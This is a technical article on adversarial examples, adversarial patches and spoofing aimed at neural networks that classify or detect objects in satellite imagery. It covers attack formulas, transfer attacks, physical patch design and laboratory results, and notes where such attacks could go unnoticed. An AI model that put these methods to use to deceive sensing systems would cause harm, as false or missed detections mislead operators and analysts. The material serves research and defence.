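# Adversarial and spoofed inputs to neural networks in satellite sensing

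## From satellite sensor to automated detection

Earth-observation satellites collect more imagery than people can examine, so operators leave much of the first sorting to neural networks. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many numerical weights, which developers adjust by training it on labelled examples. Such networks find ships, aircraft, clouds, fires and oil spills in satellite pictures. Others monitor a spacecraft's health or estimate its position from camera images. Networks can make mistakes because of haze, for example, or because the training data included no ships of a certain type, but attackers can also cause mistakes deliberately. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a trained network gives a wrong answer. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real.

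Adversarial and spoofed inputs can both produce a wrong result that is correctly formatted and has a high confidence score, while the equipment's self-checks detect no fault. The path from the sensor to the person or program that acts on the result determines where an attacker can interfere and what anyone could notice afterwards.

### The route of an image

Sentinel-2, the optical land-mapping mission that the European Space Agency (ESA) runs for the European Union, follows the traditional route, in which the data is analysed on the ground. Its camera measures reflected sunlight in several spectral bands, ranges of wavelengths that each become one layer of the image. Onboard electronics compress the measurements, and the satellite sends them to a ground station over a radio link called the downlink. A single pass can deliver a strip of imagery up to about 5,000 kilometres long, according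 to ESA's *Definitions*, a glossary for the mission.

Software on the ground then unpacks the data and corrects the brightness values in a series of steps that ESA documents. It subtracts the signal that the detectors give in darkness, evens out differences in their sensitivity, reduces signal leakage between channels and identifies defective pixels. Next it matches points in the new picture with a reference image of the same ground to refine the estimate of where the camera was pointing. It uses that estimate and a terrain model to move each pixel to its proper place on the map. It also converts brightness to reflectance, the share of incoming sunlight that the ground and atmosphere send back. Users receive only the corrected and mapped picture, which ESA's *Products and Algorithms* calls Level-1C, so an outside user who doubts a pixel cannot compare it with the raw measurement.

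The mapped picture comes in square tiles. According to hydroweb.next's *S2 TILES MASK*, they are 110 kilometres wide and start every 100 kilometres, so neighbouring tiles overlap. In the sharpest bands, where each pixel covers 10 metres of ground, a tile is about 11,000 pixels wide. That is far more than most networks take at once, so a program cuts the tile into smaller windows and passes them to the network one by one. The network's output goes to an analyst, to a customer's mapping software, or to a planning program that points another camera at the spot.

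An attacker who edits a finished tile controls the network's input values almost exactly. Painting a pattern on a roof gives less control, because the atmosphere, the optics, the corrections and the resampling all change the pattern before it reaches the network.

### What the network returns

A network's output depends on its task. A classifier takes one window and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. A detector returns boxes around objects, each with a label and a score. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, producing a mask of, for example, cloud or burnt land.

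A classifier's scores usually come from a formula called softmax. The last layer of the network computes one number *z* for each class, and the score of class *k* is

exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose the classes are ship, iceberg and open water, and the three numbers are 4, 1 and 0. The scores are then 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. They add up to one whatever the window contains. A lighthouse, for which this list has no class, would also produce three scores that add up to one, and the largest of them could be very high.

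The *Technical Specification* for aircraft detection from Planet, an American imaging company, includes a sample of the records that customers receive. The sample contains a box of 38.55 by 33.53 metres, the label "aircraft", the time of observation, the identifier of the source image and a score of 0.805. For aircraft at least 20 metres in length or wingspan, Planet reports a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.78 on its own test set. At those rates, about 13% of detections are false and the service misses about 22% of real aircraft. The imagery has a resolution of 3.7 metres, so the smallest of these aircraft spans only five or six pixels.

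Planet describes the score of 0.805 as the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. It can be read as an 80.5 per cent chance that an aircraft stood there only if somebody has checked many detections with scores near 0.8 and found that about 80 per cent of them were right. Engineers call such a network calibrated. Even then, the probability applies only to pictures like those in the check, and an attacker sets out to supply a picture that is unlike them.

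Detectors also drop any box whose score falls below a chosen threshold. If an attack lowers an aircraft's score from 0.8 to 0.2, the customer will probably never receive a doubtful record to investigate. If no other boxes remain, the detector returns an empty list, just as it should for an empty airfield.

### Three senses of "looks normal"

People who say that altered data "look normal" may mean that a person sees nothing odd in the image, that the network's output is well-formed and has a high score, or that the system reports no fault. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

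*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, gives an example in which the classifier AlexNet labelled a sharp overhead picture of an airplane "runway" with high confidence after a slight change to the picture. The difference between the original input and the altered one is called the perturbation, and here it was too faint to see.

According to ESA's description of the processing, Sentinel-2's software attaches quality masks to each image to mark lost or degraded data packets, missing data, defective pixels and saturated pixels. These are sensible checks for broken hardware and bad reception. But none of them compares the image with what was on the ground, so they would not flag a file whose pixel values had been altered but were still plausible.

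Visual inspection, quality masks and a network's output can give different results for the same image. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one area, that is designed to mislead a network. If a ship had such a pattern on its deck, anyone who opened the picture would find it strange, but if nobody opened it, the attack could go unnoticed because the detector's output could look normal and the quality masks could flag nothing. Conversely, a poor radio link may damage part of an image and trigger a quality mask while the network still labels the rest correctly. A laboratory success rate measures only the effect on the network's output, not whether a ground station would have raised an alarm.

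### Where the data can change

Weber and Franke (2024), in *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis*, identify the risks at each stage of a space application, from training data to daily use. They place data poisoning, which corrupts training data to make the trained model behave wrongly, in the training phase. They place sensor spoofing and adversarial examples later, when the trained model receives current mission data. Shigol, Peled and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, add the communication channel, where an attacker can intercept and alter data.

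An attacker can change the scene itself with paint, panels or objects. This requires no access to any computer, and every device afterwards works as intended, so the satellite takes an accurate picture of a misleading scene. The attack is difficult because the attacker cannot choose the conditions in which the satellite takes the picture. Xu and colleagues credit Wojciech Czaja and his co-workers with the first demonstration of adversarial examples in remote sensing, and report that Czaja's team had already identified the angle of view and changes in the scene over time as obstacles to physical versions.

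An attacker can also target the sensor or the signal that reaches it. Shigol and colleagues mention both lasers that blind imaging satellites and false sensor data. Blinding a camera makes its picture obviously useless, while a successful spoof yields a usable picture with false content.

Later in the process, an attacker can alter the data during transmission or while it is stored at a ground station, in an archive or on a customer's server. This gives the attacker the finest control, down to single pixel values, and researchers who run laboratory experiments on stored images in effect assume this level of access. To get it, the attacker needs a break-in, an insider or a false transmission that the receiving station fails to reject.

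The fourth place an attacker may act is the training set, and this can happen months before any effect appears. Poisoned training data can lower a model's accuracy in general or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model err only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. Ordinary tests therefore do not detect the backdoor. Weber and Franke consider a compromised insider the most likely culprit, reasoning that an outsider would find it easier to recruit an employee than to reach the data alone.

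The training set is also connected to the other three places, because operators retrain models on what their satellites record. In May 2026 Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (MHI) announced that AIRIS, its detector on a Japanese demonstration satellite, had found ships in images it took in orbit. According to MHI's *Onboard AI-Based Object Detector Utilizing a Next-Generation Space-Grade MPU "AIRIS" Successfully Detects* (2026), engineers will next retrain the network on the ground with ship images from the mission and send the new version up to the satellite. This is a sound way to improve a detector, but a false image that enters through the scene or the link could become a training example for the next version if nobody removes it.

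### What attackers want and what they know

An attacker may want an object detector to miss an object, report one that does not exist, or mislabel one, for instance by labelling a warship as a freighter. To hide an object, the attacker only needs to push its score below the detection threshold. Creating an object or forcing a particular label requires a specific output. Xu and colleagues call an attack targeted if the attacker demands a specific wrong answer and non-targeted if any wrong answer will do. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a wrong answer the attacker wanted, so a rate of 90 per cent is harder to achieve when the answer must be "runway" than when it can be anything except "airplane".

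Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the network. Xu and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker can use the network's structure, weights and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access only to the outputs. An insider or someone who steals the model files could come close to the white-box case, as could anyone attacking an operator that runs a published model unchanged.

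Many satellite systems give outsiders less access than the black-box definition includes. A customer of Planet's aircraft service sees boxes and scores but cannot submit altered images to see which ones work, because the service runs on Planet's own pictures. A detector in orbit may reveal nothing to outsiders. Attackers who cannot query the network have to build their adversarial example against a substitute and hope for transfer, meaning that the example also fools a network it was not made for. White-box results are therefore better evidence of how weak a network is than of how easily a stranger could exploit the weakness.

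### Camouflage, faults and fake pictures

Ordinary camouflage removes information. A net over a vehicle hides its outline and shadow from a human analyst as well as from any network. An adversarial pattern may leave the vehicle in plain view. It exploits the way a trained network weighs pixels, so it may fail against a network with different weights. The distinction is not sharp, since Shigol and colleagues count camouflage that deceives automated perception among the attacks on satellites. A practical way to tell the two apart is to check whether the pattern would also fool a careful person.

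Accidental faults such as dust, a dead detector element or a lost packet can spoil an image, and Shigol and colleagues note that cosmic radiation can alter the weights of a model in orbit. Weber and Franke list human error and environmental factors alongside deliberate threats. An accidental fault can lead to the same wrong answer as an attack, although nobody has searched for the fault that does the most damage. An investigator who has only the answer may be unable to tell which caused it.

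Finally, fake satellite pictures in the news are meant to deceive people rather than neural networks, and a forgery that convinces newspaper readers may have no particular effect on a ship detector.

### When the analysis moves into orbit

Older types of satellite send down every image they take, including cloudy ones, according to ESA's *New satellite demonstrates the power of AI for Earth observation*. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Satellite Intelligence* that a satellite in low orbit can reach a given ground station only a few times a day, for up to about 10 minutes each time, and that small satellites typically transmit at 30 to 100 megabits per second. At those rates, a 10-minute pass can carry at most 2.25 to 7.5 gigabytes. Operators therefore have good reason to use a neural network on board to select which images to send.

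ESA's Φsat-2, a satellite of 22 by 10 by 33 centimetres launched in August 2024, does on board most of the processing that is done on the ground for Sentinel-2. *The ESA Φsat-2 mission* (Albani, Melega and Longepe, 2026) describes how the satellite's computer corrects the brightness values, aligns the spectral bands and locates each image on the ground before any application runs. The ground sampling distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers, is 4.8 metres. Six applications then detect clouds, draw street maps, compress images, find and classify vessels, look for oil spills and algae, and detect fires. The other applications use the cloud detector's results instead of detecting clouds themselves, so its errors can pass to all of them.

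In July 2025 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tested a network that checks for clouds before a satellite takes its main image. The satellite, CogniSAT-6, is a commercial craft the size of a briefcase. It tilted forward and photographed the ground up to 500 kilometres ahead, an onboard algorithm looked for clouds, and planning software chose where to point the camera. If the scene ahead is cloudy, the satellite cancels the image. The whole sequence took 60 to 90 seconds with no human involved (NASA JPL, *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter*, 2025).

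On 25 March 2026, Planet ran an aircraft detector on its Pelican-4 satellite over an airport at Alice Springs in Australia. Planet (2026) reports 80 per cent accuracy on raw imagery for this first detection and describes the models as early versions. The company designed the whole process, from capturing the image to detecting aircraft and assigning map coordinates, to run in orbit so that customers could receive results within minutes.

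Each of these steps saves time or bandwidth but can leave less data to check later. Planet's aircraft detection service runs on the ground, so a customer who doubts a detection can download the source image and look. If a satellite sends only a box, a label and a score, the customer can check little more than whether the record is well-formed, unless the operator also keeps the image and sends it later. Compression has a milder effect. On Φsat-2, a decoder on the ground rebuilds the image from a reduced version and loses some information, which may include the faint pixel changes that an investigator would look for.

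Missed objects are harder to check than false detections. A false ship gives an analyst a place and time to examine, but a missed ship leaves no record, and if the satellite has deleted the image, the analyst cannot search it again. A wrong "cloudy" classification in a system like JPL's is worse, because the satellite never takes the main picture. A few extra cancellations would not stand out, since clouds block the view of optical satellites as much as two-thirds of the time, according to JPL.

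Operators can choose to keep more data. Φsat-2 was originally meant to send down only the results of its applications, Nicola Melega of ESA explains in ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025). During testing, the team decided to give users the corrected images as well, to help developers train and improve their applications. Security was not the stated reason, but Albani and colleagues show the satellite delivering raw data along with the results, which lets someone on the ground rerun the analysis and compare the answers.

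## Why small input changes can alter a network's answer

A neural network turns pixel values into a score through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Anyone who has the network's weights can calculate how the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Developers use this kind of calculation to train the network, and attackers use it to decide which pixels to change.

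Training and attacks both rely on the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If an image contains a ship and the network gives "ship" a probability of 0.88, the loss is 0.13. If the probability falls to 0.21, the loss rises to 1.56. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on a fixed set of images, while an attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss.

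### The attack as an optimisation problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S.

Here x is the original image, treated as a list of its pixel values in every band, and y is its correct label. L is the loss, θ is the network's weights, δ is the perturbation, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. A common choice is to let each input value change by at most ε, called the perturbation budget, so that |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1/255 is one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

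An attacker who wants a particular wrong label minimises the loss for that label. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*, instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. In their opening example, a network identified an airplane in an overhead picture with 99.81% confidence. After a change too faint to see, it labelled the picture "beach" with 99.87% confidence.

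A 256 by 256 image with three bands has 196,608 input values, so nobody can try every combination of changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a shortcut, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The gradient, ∇ₓL, lists the rate at which the loss rises as each input value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, so every input value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. The result, x′, is the adversarial example. The attacker then brings any value outside the valid range back within it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives this range as 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image. The method takes little computation because one backward pass through the network yields the whole gradient.

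Projected gradient descent repeats the step several times:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the size of each step, usually smaller than ε. Π is a projection, which brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit. The attacker recalculates the gradient at every step because the gradient changes with the image. The fast gradient sign method is the same procedure with a single step of size ε.

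To test how much the search depends on its starting point, Mądry and colleagues ran it on several test images from 100,000 random points within the budget. The final losses were almost the same each time, although the perturbations were far apart. An attacker therefore has many perturbations to choose from and seldom needs a lucky start. The search could still miss a rare, stronger perturbation, so a failed attack does not prove that an image is safe. Such proof requires certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that covers every perturbation within the budget.

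### A worked example

The simplest possible ship detector multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where n is the number of input values and b is a constant. It converts the score s into a probability of "ship" with the formula 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which is softmax for two classes. A score of 2.0 gives "ship" a probability of 0.88, and any score below zero means "no ship".

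To lower the score, the attacker subtracts ε from every value with a positive weight and adds ε to every value with a negative weight. Goodfellow and colleagues show that this lowers the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, and n is the number of values in the image. If ε is 1/255 and m is 0.001, each altered value lowers the score by only about four millionths on average, but these changes add up across the image's many values.

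| Image of 256 by 256 pixels | Input values | Shift in score | Score after attack | Probability of "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bands | 196,608 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 13 bands | 851,968 | 3.34 | −1.34 | 0.21 |

With an attack budget of 1/255, the detector still reports a ship when the image has three bands, but with the 13 bands that Sentinel-2 records, it gives "no ship" a probability of 0.79. Doubling the budget to 2/255 raises that probability to 0.99, so a wrong answer can come with a high confidence score.

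Random noise of the same size as the attack barely changes the score. If every weight has a size of 0.001 and each of the 851,968 values moves up or down by 1/255 at random, nearly all the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by less than 0.004. The attack moves the score more than 900 times as far because all its changes push the score in the same direction. A network that stays accurate despite sensor noise may therefore still fail against an adversarial example.

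The increase in the shift between three and 13 bands depends on the average weight being 0.001 in both detectors. Developers normally start training with smaller weights when a network has more inputs, to keep the scores in a workable range. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard networks before training, vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs. By that rule, the 13-band shift would be 1.6 instead of 3.34, and the answer would still be "ship", with a probability of 0.60. Training then changes the weights, so neither shift predicts how a real 13-band detector would behave.

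Real networks apply a nonlinear function after most of their many layers, so a gradient describes the network well only near the image where the attacker computed it. In the linear detector, 16 times the budget gives 16 times the shift. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites experiments by Kurakin and co-workers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which the error rate under the fast gradient sign method stayed at about 63 to 69 per cent for budgets between 2 and 32. This is probably because the method takes one long step along a gradient that soon becomes inaccurate. Projected gradient descent reduces this problem by taking shorter steps.

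### Transfer and universal perturbations

An attacker without the network's weights cannot compute the gradient directly, but can estimate it if able to submit images and read the outputs. Xu and Ghamisi (2022) point out in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* that this may take a large number of queries. An attacker who cannot do this has to design the changes on a substitute network and rely on them fooling the target network too.

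For a perturbation made for one network to fool another, the two must have learned similar things, but they do not have to be identical. A second 13-band linear detector might have weights of the same size as the first one's but sometimes with the opposite sign. A perturbation made for the first detector lowers the second one's score on inputs where the signs agree and raises it where they differ, so the effects cancel if the signs agree on half the inputs. To push the second detector's score from 2.0 to below zero, the signs must agree on about 80 per cent of the inputs.

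Goodfellow and colleagues tested this idea on handwritten digits by making adversarial examples for a deep network and giving them to two simpler models. One was a one-layer softmax classifier, which is close to linear, and the other was a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern. When the softmax classifier and the deep network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the radial network and the deep network. This fits the researchers' view that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, although they accept that this does not explain every shared mistake.

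Adversarial examples transfer less reliably between networks of very different design. Xu and Ghamisi cite earlier tests on remote-sensing images in which examples made for AlexNet fooled that network, but the newer networks ResNet and DenseNet largely resisted them. They noticed, however, that the early layers of different networks respond to a picture in similar ways. Their attack therefore alters a picture so that a substitute network's early layers respond to it as they would to a blend of ten scenes from different classes.

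"Universal" can describe adversarial examples that fool many networks, or a single perturbation that causes errors when an attacker adds it to many different images. For the linear detector, the same perturbation is best for every image because it depends only on the signs of the weights. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, so a universal perturbation is a compromise. It would suit an attacker who can alter data on a ground station's server but has no time to compute a new perturbation for each image.

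### Patterns that a camera must photograph

To apply the perturbations described so far, an attacker needs access to the image file. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, a survey of remote sensing, that these perturbations lose their effect in the physical world because they cover the whole image and are usually too faint for a camera to register. For a physical attack, the attacker instead uses an adversarial patch, which can change the pixels it covers as much as paint or print allows.

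The attacker does not know exactly how the camera will see the patch, so the optimisation has to cover a range of conditions:

maximise, over p, the average of L(θ, A(x, p, t), y) for t drawn from T.

The pattern is p, and T is the range of viewing angles, scales and lighting that the attacker expects. A(x, p, t) is a simulated picture of scene x with the pattern in it, under one set of conditions t. A computer draws many sets of conditions from T at random, simulates a picture for each, and adjusts the pattern to raise the average value of L. To hide an object from a detector, the attacker replaces L with a quantity that rises as the object's score falls.

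A single pattern made to tolerate all conditions can never do better on average than separate patterns tailored to each condition. The simulation may also leave out something that matters, such as haze or a printer's limited colours, and only a trial with a printed pattern will show how much less effective this makes the pattern.

Resolution sets a harder limit. At a ground sampling distance of 0.3 metres, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills about 90 pixels, 15 along its length and 6 across. A light stripe and a dark stripe need at least one pixel each, so at most seven pairs fit along the car and three across it, and blur from the optics and the atmosphere reduces the detail further. In the linear detector with three bands, changing all 270 of the car's input values by half the full range would move the score by only 0.135. The effect could be much larger in a real detector,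 which can give far more weight to pixels on and around the object.

In Sentinel-2's sharpest bands, where each pixel is 10 metres across, the same car covers less than a tenth of a pixel. The sensor combines light from the car and the surrounding road or field into one number per band. New paint could make that pixel a little lighter or darker, but a painted pattern would not show in the image. Even at Φsat-2's 4.8 metres per pixel, the car covers only about a third of a pixel.

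To cover 16 by 16 pixels, a physical attacker's pattern would have to be 4.8 metres wide at a sampling distance of 0.3 metres and 160 metres wide at 10 metres. The larger pattern would be too big for a vehicle but could fit on a large roof or field. Coarse resolution does not protect against an attacker who edits the stored file.

### Competing explanations

The formulas show how to exploit a sensitive network but not why ordinary training produces one. Researchers disagree about the cause. The answer matters to satellite operators because the proposed causes are the number of inputs, the training data and the way a network stores information.

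Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small input changes can alter a deep network's answer because the network is too close to linear, since developers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. Earlier writers had suspected that deep networks were too irregular. Results from a radial basis function network support the linearity argument. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence when wrong was only 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a conventional deep network. However, the group could not train deeper radial basis function networks to work well.

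*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests the linear explanation. If the explanation held exactly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in one region where the network behaves as a single linear function. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the network's response changed slope more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, but many small changes can still add up, which explains why attacks that need little computation work.

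Other theories are geometric. A classifier divides the space of possible images with boundaries between the classes, and for some kinds of data, any such boundary provably passes close to most images. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) instead suspect overfitting, which lets the boundary lie close to the data where a better one would not. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) object that unavoidable closeness cannot fully explain adversarial examples, since researchers have trained reasonably robust networks on standard image collections.

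Ilyas and colleagues argue that the cause lies in the training data, which contains non-robust features, patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training for accuracy alone does not stop a network from relying on these patterns. To test this, the team slightly altered each training picture until a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, and stored it under that label. To a person, nearly all the pictures would look mislabelled. Yet new networks trained on them could classify unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they reached 63.3% accuracy when the wrong labels were random and 43.7% when the labels followed a fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

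This result is strong evidence that the perturbations carried real information about the classes, which overfitting would not easily explain. It could also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since two networks trained on similar data will probably learn the same fragile patterns. The team does not claim that these patterns are the only cause, and notes that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not use them.

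*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) disputes how useful non-robust features are. Li's team extracted these features from Tiny-ImageNet, another photograph collection, and trained networks on them in several ways. Networks trained with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave. Networks trained by contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture, reached only 7.4%. The team concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of training. They also found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, so an attacker might need to know the target's training method as well as its training data.

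Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so changing one feature disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that this is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using small artificial networks whose internal arrangement they could control. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched those they had predicted from that arrangement. Transfer of adversarial examples between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements became more alike. When a network had a separate dimension for each class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

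The predicted and actual effects on the other classes matched less closely in larger networks trained on photographs. With two dimensions to represent CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation was 0.89. With ten dimensions it fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but removing it from the final layer does not make an image classifier safe. Stevinson and colleagues also say that superposition is not necessary for vulnerability.

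Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to join the two accounts. In a small artificial network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, training on attacked inputs made the network discard exactly the 70 weak features, which reduced superposition. However, Elimadi defined non-robust features as weak ones from the start, and the network reconstructed its inputs rather than classifying pictures.

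These explanations can all be partly right. The experiments behind them used digits, everyday photographs or artificial data, so they don't show which cause matters most in a ship or cloud detector. The superposition results give operators a reason to test networks that developers have compressed to fit on a satellite, since those networks may have fewer dimensions for representing features.

### What the theory leaves open

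The formulas assume that the attacker controls the exact values that enter the network. In a working system, processing after the attacker's change can alter those values, and rounding alone can erase the smallest perturbations. For example, a program that cuts a Sentinel-2 tile into windows of 256 by 256 pixels makes about 1,850 windows, and a perturbation designed for one may fail if the program cuts the tile a few pixels further along. An attacker can average over these possible changes, as with viewing conditions, but must know roughly what they are.

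The perturbation budget, ε, is also a poor measure of how difficult an attack is in practice. Researchers keep ε small so that a person would not notice the change. If nobody looks at the image, or if the network uses infrared bands that people rarely view, an attacker could make larger changes unnoticed. An attacker who paints a roof, however, cannot change every pixel in the scene, even by 1/255.

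An operator cannot use an optimisation problem to estimate how likely someone is to obtain the weights, break into a ground station or find a good substitute network. The loss also covers only one answer from one network. If an operator compares several passes over the same harbour, a ship that disappears from one image may still appear in the next.

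## Laboratory attacks on63 images

Researchers test whether the calculations work on overhead pictures by editing image files and running trained networks on them. These tests involve no satellite, radio link or analyst, so a team can attack thousands of pictures and count the errors exactly. Most of the tests target scene classifiers.

These experiments repeatedly use two image collections, UC Merced (UCM) and AID. UCM holds 2,100 aerial photographs, 100 for each of 21 classes such as harbour and runway, at 0.3 metres per pixel. AID holds 10,000 Google Earth images in 30 classes, at about 0.5 to 8 metres per pixel.

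### The same place on several dates

Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, edited image files to imitate an attacker who lays something on the ground. The images came from Functional Map of the World, a collection of over a million satellite images. They attacked a published classifier, a version of the network DenseNet that assigns each image separately to one of 63 classes.

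The team kept 66 places with at least eight usable views each. They left out steep viewing angles, heavy cloud and low sun, and used only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The attack was a flat, opaque square in the middle of the picture, built from single-colour half-metre tiles. With full knowledge of the network, the team chose colours that would make it label the picture "crop field", "hospital", "office building" or "park". They set no fixed limit on the change to each pixel, but penalised colours that stood out from the scene beneath. They scaled the square to cover the same area of ground in every view.

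| Width of square | Views the attacker had | Chosen wrong label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% |
| 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% |

In the worst case, accuracy fell from 100% to 32.7%. The attack's success rates include every view of a place, even those used to design the square. In a sequence of eight views, a square that worked only on the view it was designed for would score 12.5%. The 30-metre square scored 11.9%, so knowing a single view probably gave the attacker little control over the label on other dates. With four known views, up to half the views in a sequence were used to design the square, so the 53.1% success rate may also overstate its success on new dates.

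The effect was fragile. With the square in place, the classifier called the first view of one helipad an office building but labelled a very similar second view correctly. The pictures of each place did not line up exactly, so the square's position shifted slightly between them. The squares were also less effective in large scenes such as stadiums and shopping malls, where they covered fewer of the pixels that reached the network.

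None of the six experiments tested a plain or random square of the same size for comparison. A 50-metre square in the middle of a picture can hide the object the classifier should recognise, so the pattern may not have caused some of the errors in the last column. The rate for a chosen wrong label is better evidence of the pattern's effect, because covering a building should seldom produce "crop field". Czaja and colleagues did not measure how confident the classifier was in its wrong answers.

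### Attacks on networks the attacker cannot see

Xu and Ghamisi dropped the assumption that the attacker has the target network's weights. Their adversarial examples are meant to fool many networks, but each image still needs its own perturbation.

Their method needs a decoy picture from a different class than the picture under attack. To make one, they take a random picture from each of ten classes and average them pixel by pixel. In a variant, they cut a horizontal strip from each of the ten pictures and stack the strips. They run the decoy and the picture under attack through a substitute network, stopping at its first pooling layer. This early layer condenses the network's map of edges and textures, and different networks produce similar maps at this stage.

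The attack then changes the picture to

maximise −D(f(x′), f(m)) + β · L(θ, x′, y).

Here m is the decoy, x′ is the altered picture, and f gives the values at the pooling layer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two patterns of values differ, so the first term moves the altered picture's early features closer to the decoy's. The second term is the ordinary loss on the substitute network, with a small weight β. Xu and Ghamisi take five gradient steps and keep a running total of the gradients, called momentum, to keep the direction steady from step to step. They give the perturbation level as 1 without a unit, so it is hard to compare with other budgets.

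In one test, the team made examples on ResNet18 and tried them on Inception-v3, a network of quite different design. With the ordinary loss alone, Inception-v3 mislabelled 31.7% of the UCM pictures. Adding the decoy raised this to 64.6%, and momentum raised it to 70.9%. On AID the three figures were 56.4%, 64.5% and 77.0%, so the decoy helped much less there. But the attack fooled ResNet18 itself on only about 83% of the UCM pictures, compared with 100% for a conventional attack.

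Xu and Ghamisi published a set of these examples as a benchmark. They made the classification examples on ResNet18 with the stacked strips and tested 16 networks, including these five:

| Network | UCM before | UCM after | AID before | AID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (substitute) | 95.9% | 3.0% | 94.8% | 0.02% |
| DenseNet121 | 97.0% | 17.1% | 95.5% | 10.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 96.3% | 24.9% | 93.0% | 23.5% |
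| AlexNet | 90.3% | 30.9% | 89.7% | 18.3% |
| RegNetX-8GF | 97.1% | 40.8% | 96.2% | 19.2% |

These are large drops for an attacker who never queried the targets. However, the substitute and target models shared the same training images and list of classes. An outsider attacking a commercial service would have neither, and the study does not show how well the attack would transfer without them.

The researchers also attacked segmentation networks, using aerial images of Vaihingen, Germany, with 9-centimetre pixels and QuickBird satellite images of Zurich with 0.62-metre pixels. They scored the networks by mean F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results. After an attack built on another network, SegNet's score fell from 78.7% to 17.8% on Vaihingen and from 75.6% to 35.6% on Zurich. PSPNet's fell from 83.1% to 21.4% on Vaihingen but only from 77.6% to 65.4%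 on Zurich.

The attacks reduced the performance of all 14 segmentation networks less on the satellite pictures than on the aerial ones. Each test set held only five pictures, so this is weak evidence that satellite images are safer, but it shows that results from low-flying aircraft may not apply to satellites.

Three years later, Liu, Wang and colleagues argued in *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) that averaging whole pictures destroys too many of the features that identify a ship. They worked on a harder task, distinguishing 42 types of ship and 20 types of aircraft in Google Earth pictures. They used six networks, including VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The perturbation budget was 16, presumably in brightness steps out of 255.

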